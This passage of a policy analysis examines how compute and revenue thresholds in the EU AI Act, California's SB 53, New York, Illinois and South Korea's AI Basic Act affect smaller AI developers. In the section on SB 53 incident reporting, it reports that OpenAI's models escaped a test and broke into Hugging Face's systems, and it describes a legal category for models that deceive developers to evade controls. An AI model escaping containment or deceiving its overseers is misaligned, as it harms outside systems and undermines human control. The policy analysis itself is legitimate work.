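Outside estimates also tend to exaggerate the compute of efficient developers. When a company publishes too little about its training, Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. For an earlier DeepSeek model, it gave 4.6 times the true figure. A regulator that relied on such estimates would wrongly suspect the most efficient developers of crossing the threshold, so a start-up that trains efficiently has good reason to keep clear records of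 its compute.

### What counts as training compute

Even with accurate records, it may be unclear whether a model is above the threshold. Developers increasingly follow the main run with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. All the training after both the main run and the extension to longer texts took only 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours. For the later DeepSeek-V3.2, such training cost more than 10% as much as the main run, according to *DeepSeek V4*, an online summary of the company's models.

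Adding the same share would raise DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute from 9.7 × 10^24 to about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would be exempt if regulators counted only the main training run, as Heim and Koessler propose, but it would be presumed to have systemic risk under the AI Act, which also counts later training.

A small amount of reinforcement learning would bring DeepSeek-V4-Pro up to the threshold. Its main training run fell about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more. If DeepSeek trained the model on every token it generated, its total training compute would reach the threshold after about 760 billion tokens, or 2% of the number in the main run.

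Distillation also makes training compute harder to count. DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of V4 for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. It is unclear whether the Commission's exclusion for parent models also covers specialists built only as steps towards the final model. If it does, a developer could move much of its training into specialists and report a lower total. If it doesn't, a small company that distils its own specialists would have to count more compute than one that distils a competitor's finished model.

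Developers can also improve a model's answers without more training by letting it reason longer before it replies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about a quarter as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but achieved comparable results on reasoning tests when it could use more computation per question. It still did worse on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks. No training threshold counts the computation used to answer questions. This helps smaller developers, who can offer stronger reasoning without a larger training run and pay for the extra computation only as customers use it.

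### Who a fixed threshold constrains

Groups that adapt other companies' models gain the most from these changes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is free to download, and its main training run was well below the EU's threshold. Hospitals or small software companies that build on such models depend less on whether the largest developers keep releasing theirs. DeepSeek's record also supports Ball's view that a developer can often reduce compute without giving up much. If a start-up wants a model about as good as the previous year's best, a fixed threshold will restrict it less each year.

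The prospects are worse for a laboratory that trains a new model every year on a constant budget. If it had started with DeepSeek-V3's compute in December 2024, it would cross 10^25 FLOP in about September 2027, only because computation had become cheaper. It would have started with about a twelfth of the compute of GPT-4o, the largest model released in 2024 by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute of the largest language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, the laboratory would have fallen to about one three-hundredth of the largest model's compute by the time the stricter duties applied to it.

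That seems unfair if the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, but reasonable if the concern is what a model can do. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the laboratory's 2027 model would match one trained with about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP using the methods of late 2024, more than four times the compute of GPT-4o. Criminals could do more with it than with GPT-4o, however good the leading models had become. But defenders would also have better tools, and anyone looking for dangerous help might already have access to stronger models.

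Cheaper computation also weakens the argument that anyone who can afford to cross the threshold can afford to comply. If compliance cost $1 million per model, it would equal 7% of the computing bill for a 10^25 FLOP model today and 24% in three years. For a 10^26 FLOP model, the share would rise from 0.7% to 2.4%. Unless compliance becomes cheaper as quickly as computation does, a fixed threshold will burden smaller developers more each year, even if it was fair to them at first.

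## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws

As computation becomes cheaper, a fixed compute threshold applies to companies with less and less money. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, limits this effect by adding a revenue threshold. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP have a few light duties, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety plan. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. SB 53 probably placed very little burden on smaller developers in its first year. It also gave the public less information than it could have, mostly for reasons unrelated to compute.

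### Lighter and fuller duties

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. The table is based on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's final text from September 2025.

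| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety plan, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
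| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models inside the company | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | No | Yes |

A developer below the revenue threshold has to do little to comply. It must publish basic facts about the model, including its release date, the languages it supports and any restrictions on its use. These can go in the technical description that companies commonly publish with a new model. If this took 100 hours at $150 an hour, it would cost $15,000, or about 0.01% of the computing bill for a run at 10^26 FLOP. The developer only has to file an incident report after a serious incident, and the report is due within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

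The safety plan takes more work. A large frontier developer has to explain how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also has to describe its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this, but companies have to say whether and how they manage these risks and then follow their own plans.

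Two full-time employees could probably write and maintain these documents. At an illustrative $300,000 each, they would cost 0.12% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold. Testing for dangerous abilities costs much more, but SB 53 largely lets each company decide how much of it to do. That keeps the law cheap to obey, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague, because a vague plan contains fewer commitments that the company could break.

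SB 53 exempts groups that adapt other companies' models, because it defines a frontier developer by how much compute the developer itself has used. The start-up that spends $44 million on 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has no duties under the law, whether it trains its own model or fine-tunes someone else's. SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act each covered at least one of these cases. If falling prices let the start-up use more than 10^26 FLOP in three years, California would require it to publish a page of facts and report serious incidents.

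### How the bill changed in 2025

Scott Wiener added these duties to SB 53 in July 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the bill then had a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP but no dollar threshold, unlike the bill before New York's governor at the time. Every company that trained a model above that compute threshold would have had to publish a full safety plan.

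Later that month an Assembly committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to its July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). In September the legislature raised the figure to $500 million and created the lighter duties for companies below it. Adam Billen, who supported the bill, described these duties to legislators as "new transparency requirements for small developers", according to a transcript from CalMatters, a news organisation that covers Californian politics.

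| Yearly revenue of a developer above 10^26 FLOP | Early July 2025 | Mid-July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | Exempt | Lighter duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $600 million | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The final text is a sensible compromise for the company with $50 million. The company has to disclose some information, but the cost is too small to affect what it trains. The company with $300 million gained much more from the September change, though its need for help is less obvious.

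The legislature also removed a power in the early text that would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation from 2027. Start-ups therefore lost the possibility that the attorney general would raise the compute threshold as training became cheaper. The removal did not protect them from a lower threshold, because the July text had already limited the attorney general to covering well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller developers turned out to be dangerous, the attorney general could only propose a new law.

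California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations, so the threshold may well stay at 10^26 FLOP for years. The revenue threshold makes this less of a problem than in the EU, because a start-up that crosses the compute threshold takes on only the lighter duties.

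Several other changes in September did little for start-ups and mainly benefited companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The legislature dropped a plan for yearly outside audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It let companies report the risks of their internal models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. It also limited the duties to models above 10^26 FLOP, whereas the July text had included a covered company's smaller models. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

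Some of the trade associations that had opposed SB 1047 still opposed SB 53 at that point, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which wanted further amendments. Anthropic supported the bill.

### The investors' case for revenue

In May 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had campaigned against SB 1047, made a detailed case for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025). The paper argues that neither compute nor training cost can separate start-ups from large companies. A start-up has to spend heavily on training to compete, so a threshold based on spending classifies it as a large company before it has any customers. A company with high revenue, by contrast, has succeeded in the market and can pay for lawyers and auditors.

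They add that training costs are hard to attribute. If one company spends $40 million training a model and another spends $10 million fine-tuning it, a regulator has to decide whether the second company's model cost $10 million or $50 million. Distillation raises the same question, because a small model may owe much of its ability to an expensive one. A start-up could lose its exemption if a regulator added the two costs together. These are good objections to a vaguely written law, but a legislature can answer them with a clear definition. SB 53 counts only the developer's own compute, and the EU's guidelines exclude the training of a distilled model's parent.

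One of Appenzeller and Perault's estimates weakens their argument. They estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, in research, experiments and failed attempts. A company that can spend $139 million on a final run of 10^26 FLOP might then be spending about $1.4 billion on the whole project, and could easily afford a safety plan. Appenzeller and Perault conclude that a $100 million cost threshold would cover many start-ups if it included research costs. However, SB 1047's $100 million threshold counted only the cost of the computation used for training.

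Critics of compute thresholds are more convincing when they argue that the thresholds quickly go out of date as chips improve. They doubt that regulators can adjust the thresholds fast enough, and the EU has kept its own at 10^25 FLOP, which supports their view. A revenue threshold avoids this problem because $500 million in sales indicates a large business whatever chips cost.

Andreessen Horowitz profits when the start-ups it invests in grow, and a revenue threshold exempts them while they still live on investors' money. That interest may explain how high a threshold the firm would like, though it isn't a reason to reject the argument. Appenzeller and Perault reasonably object that a Colorado proposal with a threshold of $5 million would cover many start-ups. They much prefer a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion, which would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

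The argument is weakest for a developer with a lot of funding and little revenue. Suppose a company has raised $2 billion, sells $20 million of services a year and spends $417 million training a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI had estimates above 10^26 FLOP for only a handful of models in 2025, so this would have been one of the largest in the world. A law with only a revenue threshold would impose no duties on the company, and SB 53 imposes the lighter ones. But the company could pay the two employees in the earlier example with 0.03% of the money it has raised.

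Revenue is a poor measure of what such a company can afford. The revenue test in the American audit rule has the same weakness, but that rule mainly protects shareholders, who can avoid a company whose accounts they don't trust. People harmed by a dangerous AI model would not have been able to avoid the risk that way.

The revenue test also lags, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If the company's sales jumped from $20 million in 2026 to $600 million in 2027, its fuller duties would begin in January 2028. By then, the model behind those sales might have been on the market for a year.

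A revenue threshold alone would also cover the wrong companies. A supermarket chain with $5 billion in revenue would need a plan for preventing catastrophes if it fine-tuned a small model to answer customers' questions. SB 53 avoids this by applying its fuller duties only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds.

Because the law combines the thresholds, a well-funded start-up with few customers escapes most of its requirements. The legislature seems to have accepted this knowingly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, describes the thresholds as an attempt to cover the largest developers while sparing smaller companies. The law's text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant risk of catastrophe and require further legislation.

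### The fear of two cliffs

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry companies might stay under the law's two thresholds by training models with just under 10^26 FLOP or arranging their business to keep revenue below $500 million. It estimates that five to eight companies exceed the revenue threshold and fall under the law. Its claim that no existing model had used more than 10^26 FLOP conflicts with Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-3 and at least two other models.

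The $500 million revenue threshold is unlikely to deter many companies from growing. Suppose the fuller duties cost $5 million a year, a high estimate, and a company keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. The extra profit then covers the cost once revenue is $10 million above the threshold. Only a company that expected to stay between $500 million and $510 million would gain from turning customers away, and a company that had just spent over $100 million on training would hope to grow much faster.

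A company could instead delay a few invoices from December to January and put off the fuller duties for a year. American companies did something similar when they released more bad news in the quarter when the law measured their market value. The public would lose some information, but the delay wouldn't make the company's models worse. Splitting the business into smaller companies wouldn't help, because the law adds affiliates' revenue together.

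A company's incentive to stay below the compute threshold depends on its revenue. A start-up with little revenue would save perhaps $15,000 by stopping at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so it has almost no reason to. A company with $600 million in revenue would take on all the duties as soon as it trained its first model above 10^26 FLOP. If those duties cost $5 million in the first year, they would add 3.6% to the computing bill for that run. This could matter to a mid-sized laboratory with modest profits, though it seems more likely to change the timing of a large model than to prevent it.

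Brookings gives no example of a company that limited its compute to stay below either threshold, though public estimates of compute are too rough to rule this out. Crossing the threshold costs little, which is a better reason to think that smaller developers have rarely avoided it.

Exempt companies may still bear some of the cost. Brookings expects risk assessments and published safety procedures to become normal in fundraising and acquisitions, and says that some venture investors worry about what this will cost start-ups. Others see good safety procedures as a sign that a young company is well run. Writing a safety plan to please an investor takes a start-up some time, but after a year of AI incidents in the news, investors might well have asked for one even without SB 53.

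### The New York and Illinois laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computation. It applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent over $100 million in total on training covered models.

It also covered distilled models, meaning smaller models that a developer trained using a covered model, if their own computing cost was above $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. This clause could easily have alarmed start-ups, which often make good models cheaply by training them on the answers of larger ones.

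The distillation clause would rarely have applied to start-ups, however. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a model would have had no duties unless it had made 17 such models, because its total spending would otherwise have been below $100 million. The clause mattered mainly for the largest developers, which distil cheaper models from their own biggest ones. A company might use its biggest model only internally and sell the smaller one to millions of people. Without the clause, the smaller model could have been exempt.

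Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The final law keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold but replaces the spending tests with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. A start-up below that revenue therefore avoids the fuller duties, regardless of how it makes its models. The law also lowers the June version's maximum penalties, which Brookings gives as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

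New York's law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a stricter rule than California's. But it lacks California's protection for whistleblowers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as measures built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that has written a safety plan for California can reuse most of it elsewhere, so each additional state adds much less cost than the first. Reporting deadlines are a partial exception, because a company that operates in several states has to be ready for the shortest one. OpenAI can keep lawyers and engineers on call at weekends, but a laboratory with 50 employees would find a 72-hour deadline much harder to meet than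 a 15-day one.

### What companies disclosed in the first year

SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the AI Act, which lets developers give their safety plans to regulators in private. How much the public gained is less clear, because Brookings notes that large companies already claimed to follow many of the practices in the law. Anthropic made a similar point about itself when it endorsed the bill. For these companies, the main effect was probably to turn voluntary promises into legal duties.

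A dispute in September 2026 shows why that can be useful. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments for its models, including the risk of losing control of them, but had not done so for its latest releases. Before 2026, the group could only have accused OpenAI of breaking its word, but under SB 53 the omission could lead to a fine of up to $1 million.

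The public has learned nothing so far from the incident reports required by SB 53. The reports can't be obtained through public records requests, and even the copies that legislators see may omit companies' trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California's Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027, without naming companies.

It isn't clear whether companies have filed any reports under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked about this at a hearing on 10 August 2026. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not mention any reports, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

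SB 53's lighter duties for smaller developers have attracted little attention. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes SB 53 as a law for developers with more than $500 million in revenue and omits the lighter duties. Since the committee helped to write the law, the omission suggests that these duties have probably not troubled many start-ups.

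### Why California received no report on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Snow told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, but did not say which threshold. Bauer-Kahan replied by listing the law's criteria for compute, money and harm together.

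The reason matters for smaller developers. If OpenAI's models were exempt because they used too little compute, legislators might want to lower the threshold, which would extend the law to more companies. If the law's definition of an incident was too narrow, they could widen it without covering any more companies.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident seems to be the main reason the law didn't require a report on the break-in. The law treats a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. KQED also gives the definition as the reason, and a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was never meant to require a report on every security breach at an AI company. Revenue can't be the explanation, because the duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer.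 Compute is harder to rule out, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training totals.

One category requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. KQED writes that the law therefore excluded the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that is debatable, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it. In December, Bauer-Kahan's office still considered it unclear whether the company should have reported the incident, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

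The bill's July 2025 text would probably have required a report, because it covered any loss of control that damaged someone's money or property, with no minimum amount. The legislature removed that wording in September, when it made the other changes that mostly helped large companies. California therefore gave up information about one of the world's best-funded developers, with almost no benefit to smaller ones.

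Two reports from November 2026 support a wider definition. The state's review of its AI safety laws recommends expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They see the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy, and confidential reports that companies rarely have to file won't produce much evidence.

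The compute threshold may have mattered in another case, Anthropic's own recent incidents. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, told the August hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should be lower, since less capable models were also doing dangerous things. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below 10^26 FLOP. Legislators could close this gap by restoring another part of the July text, which applied to all of a covered company's general-purpose models. Anthropic would then have to report incidents with its smaller models, while a start-up that trained a similar one would remain exempt.

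### Proposals to extend SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Its support should do little to reassure smaller developers, because a company with billions in revenue can absorb stricter rules more easily than they can, and so may favour rules that would hurt them.

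The state's November recommendations would be a much greater change. They include baseline safety standards for "all AI companies", with independent testing during a model's training, development and release. If the legislature took "all" literally, it would abolish the exemption that shaped SB 53. A ten-person company that fine-tunes an open model for hospitals would need an outside tester, whose fee could easily exceed what the company spent on training. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models. A law without a compute threshold would answer that criticism, but it would impose testing costs on smaller developers.

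Bauer-Kahan introduced a narrower bill in December. It would lower the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from more than 50 to one, and let the state shut down a model in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the bill would also lower the threshold at which companies must write safety plans and report incidents, a change that Wiener supports.

The effect on smaller developers would depend on which threshold lawmakers lowered. With a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the same revenue test, a start-up that spent $14 million on training would have only the lighter duties. A much lower revenue threshold would require full safety plans from young companies that had just started making sales. It would still miss the company with $2 billion from investors unless the threshold fell below $20 million. A test that counted money raised as well as revenue would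 cover that company without covering the poorer ones.

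## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its start-ups

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets safety duties for some models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and other duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, that apply to companies of any size. Most of the questions companies have sent to the government's online help desk are about duties that have no compute threshold, but the government believed that no model in the world met the conditions for the safety duties when the Act took effect. The Korean case can therefore provide more evidence about rules without a threshold than about the threshold.

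### Duties with and without a compute threshold

The Act sets out the duties, and a more detailed enforcement decree sets the compute threshold. Both apply to companies that develop AI and to companies that build products on someone else's model. The table is based on *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

| Duty | When it applies | Test of size |
|---|---|---|
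| Tell users in advance that a product uses AI | The product uses generative or "high-impact" AI | None |
| Label AI-generated output | The product uses generative AI | None |
| Check whether a system is high-impact | The company offers any AI product or service | None |
| Manage risks, explain the system, protect users and supervise it | The system is high-impact | None |
| Manage a model's risks throughout its life and report to the ministry | The model meets three conditions, including 10^26 FLOP | Training compute |
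| Appoint a representative in South Korea | The company has no office there and is large, or has been fined for ignoring an order | Revenue or number of users |

The safety duties apply only to models that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, use cutting-edge technology and are likely to affect people's fundamental rights widely and seriously. The last two conditions are vague, but they can only exclude models that meet the compute threshold, not add models below it. The start-up that spends $44 million on 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore be sure that its model is exempt, however capable it is. It could not have been sure of this under SB 1047's early performance clause.

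The labelling rules apply to far more companies. For most output, a company may use either a label that people can see or hear, or a mark that only a machine can read. But a realistic fake image or video needs a label that people can recognise. AI that a company uses only internally is exempt, and so are products that obviously use AI.

High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, in fields such as health care, recruitment and lending. A company that offers such a system must write plans for managing its risks and explaining its results, have people supervise it, and keep records for five years. The company must also publish the main parts of those plans, except for trade secrets. The developer of a model above the compute threshold only has to send its results to the ministry. A small recruitment company could have to tell the public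 more about its safeguards than the developer of one of the world's largest models.

SB 53 exempts the ten-person company that fine-tunes an open model for hospitals, but South Korea's AI Basic Act requires it to check whether its product is high-impact and to tell users that the product relies on generative AI. If these tasks took 100 hours at an illustrative $150 an hour, they would cost $15,000, more than four times the $3,400 that the company might spend on fine-tuning. Meeting the full set of high-impact duties would cost more.

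The Act requires a foreign company without a Korean office to appoint a local representative if it had at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in revenue the previous year, 10 billion won ($6.8 million) in revenue from AI services, or an average of more than a million daily users in South Korea. The legislature could have used a similar size test to exempt small Korean firms from some of the labelling or high-impact duties.

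### Whether any Korean model is above the threshold

When the Act took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the safety duties (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Korea Herald). So neither Korean start-ups nor large Korean companies had to comply with these duties at first.

The claim about foreign models is surprising, because Epoch AI had already estimated that at least three models, including xAI's Grok 4, were above 10^26 FLOP. The government may have doubted those estimates or decided that the models did not meet one of the other two conditions. In the second case, the duties cover fewer models than the 10^26 threshold alone would.

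The ministry does not seem to have said since then whether a Korean model has crossed the threshold. But in October 2026 the government expanded its programme for developing Korean models, aiming to surpass open models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI, 박 (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times (*독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*).

A Korean laboratory could probably reach that goal without coming close to 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the leading Chinese open models, used about a tenth of that in its main training run. A model with the same 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach Korea's threshold, ten times as many as DeepSeek used. The threshold could matter if the government later wants a model that can compete with the largest American ones, but its developer would have a very large budget and state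 support.

### What companies ask and complain about

The ministry runs a help desk for companies that are unsure how the Act applies to them. It had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, according to another Electronic Times article, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026).

| Subject of the enquiry | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, including labels | 212 | 46% |
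| Whether a system is high-impact | 117 | 25% |
| Everything else | 132 | 29% |

Some of the remaining 132 enquiries may have been about the safety duties, but the compute threshold can't have prompted more questions than the high-impact rules, which were the second most common subject. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, likewise reported around the time the Act took effect that the industry expected the labelling and high-impact rules to affect it most.

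One complaint about labelling is that invisible marks save companies little trouble, because the ministry's guidelines require a company that uses one to also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Another complaint is that the Act gives the labelling duty to the wrong company. A lawyer quoted by 조 argues that making model developers responsible would be more efficient, because they have the technical means to add an invisible mark. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model may not have those means.

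The main complaint about the high-impact rules is that it is unclear what exactly counts as a "significant" effect. Jie reports that in January the government considered no Korean service to be high-impact, because it understood the term to mean fully automated systems in critical sectors, such as fully self-driving cars. Yet 117 enquiries were about whether a system qualified. Companies have to check even if the answer is nearly always no, and Digital Today found that companies expected the category to grow as AI improves.

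A compute threshold avoids most of this cost. A company that has spent $1 million on training knows it is far below 10^26 FLOP and doesn't need a lawyer to confirm it. This advantage for small firms doesn't show up in a count of a law's duties.

The help desk figures are still weak evidence about start-ups. They do not separate small firms from large ones, and a company that asks a question may find the rule easy to follow once it has the answer. The labelling rules also apply to thousands of products, so they would produce more enquiries than a rule for the largest models even if they burdened each company less. A survey of start-ups would be better evidence, especially if it covered which duties had led them to drop or delay a product.

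Some critics objected to the compute threshold itself. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by a Washington think tank, called labelling and compute thresholds "blunt obligations" and argued for judging AI by its performance instead. ITIF was not arguing for start-ups in particular, and it also thought the Act favoured small and medium-sized firms so much that Korean companies might not grow large enough to compete abroad.

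### The grace period and support for small firms

The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so they could not begin before late January 2027. During this time it will investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or violations of human rights. Officials have said they may extend the grace period.

Even after that, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. That is a lot for a ten-person company but only about 0.015% of the computing bill for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The fine is therefore too small to deter the companies the compute threshold is meant to cover.

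*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, explains that the minister can order a company to stop offering a high-impact system until the required safeguards are in place. Such an order could cost a start-up much more than the fine, because the start-up might have only one product, whereas a large company could keep selling its other products while it fixed the problem. Investors would therefore have more reason to worry about the order.

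The help desk gives companies confidential advice and lets them remain anonymous. Its advisers helped draft the detailed rules, according to Digital Today. Their advice is valuable to a start-up without its own lawyers, but it can't remove duties the Act imposes. Demand seems to have been highest at the beginning. By the end of March, weekly consultations had fallen to a third of their earlier level, according to a headline listed alongside ZDNet Korea's article *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026).

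The Act also offers small firms help unrelated to compliance. The Ministry of Science and ICT's list of its articles (2026) includes special support for small and medium-sized enterprises, help with the cost of using AI products and measures to promote new businesses. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products and services first, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). A start-up that won a government contract this way might gain far more than it spent on labels. Comparing Korean start-ups before and after the Act would therefore measure the combined effect of the subsidies and the duties.

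### Amendments and proposals in 2026

안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, an article for the news site iNews24, that legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. Two would ease the labelling rules. One would exempt simple editing, such as correcting the colours in a photograph. The other would require model developers to add machine-readable marks and companies that use their models to add labels that people can recognise. This would help start-ups that build apps, but a start-up that trains its own small model would have to add the machine-readable marks, because the duty would not depend on compute.

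Other bills would add duties. One would extend the high-impact rules to systems that assign work or manage staff, which small software companies commonly make. Another would require companies to limit in advance what their AI agents may do. A third would let the state designate and supervise models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. This power could cover a small developer with a dangerous model, depending on how the government used it, much as the European Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP.

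The ministry has also been preparing its own changes. In March it set up a 50-member study group with panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society, and in September a smaller group began drafting clauses. 이 reports that the ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year.

In November the national committee on AI strategy decided that the government should generally amend existing laws before writing new ones. For companies, it should prefer clarifying current rules to adding duties, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, an article on ZDNet Korea. That suits start-ups whose main difficulty is working out whether a rule applies to them. As an exception, the committee wants new legislation quickly for misuse that endangers people's lives or rights and that existing laws can't deal with.

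### How far the first year can be a guide

The Korean evidence, like the evidence on the EU's data protection rules, supports the view that duties without a size exemption are a greater threat to small firms than a high compute threshold. But the ministry has not yet fined anyone under the Act's normal rules, and companies may not have spent much on compliance while they wait for the grace period to end. Enquiries could rise again when it does.

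South Korea's experience is much weaker evidence of how a threshold affects companies near it. If no model met the conditions, no company had compliance costs to report, and few Korean start-ups could have realistically planned to train a model that large. The lack of complaints therefore doesn't show whether the safety duties are cheap or very expensive to comply with. Companies might have made different enquiries if the same duties had applied at 10^25 FLOP.

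## The 2026 dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25

In the United States, the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP became a political dispute in October 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already proposed federal duties for developers of models above 10^26 FLOP. Politico then published a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, warned that the lower threshold would harm start-ups. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that a threshold of 10^26 would not cover most of the company's recent models.

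Under all of these proposals, a start-up's obligations would depend on its revenue or spending as well as its training compute. Anthropic's published proposal would exempt a start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and had few customers. The leaked draft would cover the same start-up at least in part, so Sacks's case is stronger against the draft than against the Anthropic proposal behind it.

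### Whom each proposal would cover

| Proposal (2026) | Compute threshold | Lighter duties | Fuller duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | 10^26 FLOP | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue | Large developers, defined much as in state law ($500 million in revenue) |
| FRONTIER Act, July | 10^26 FLOP | Any developer above the compute threshold | Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
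| Anthropic's framework, June | 10^25 FLOP | Nobody | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
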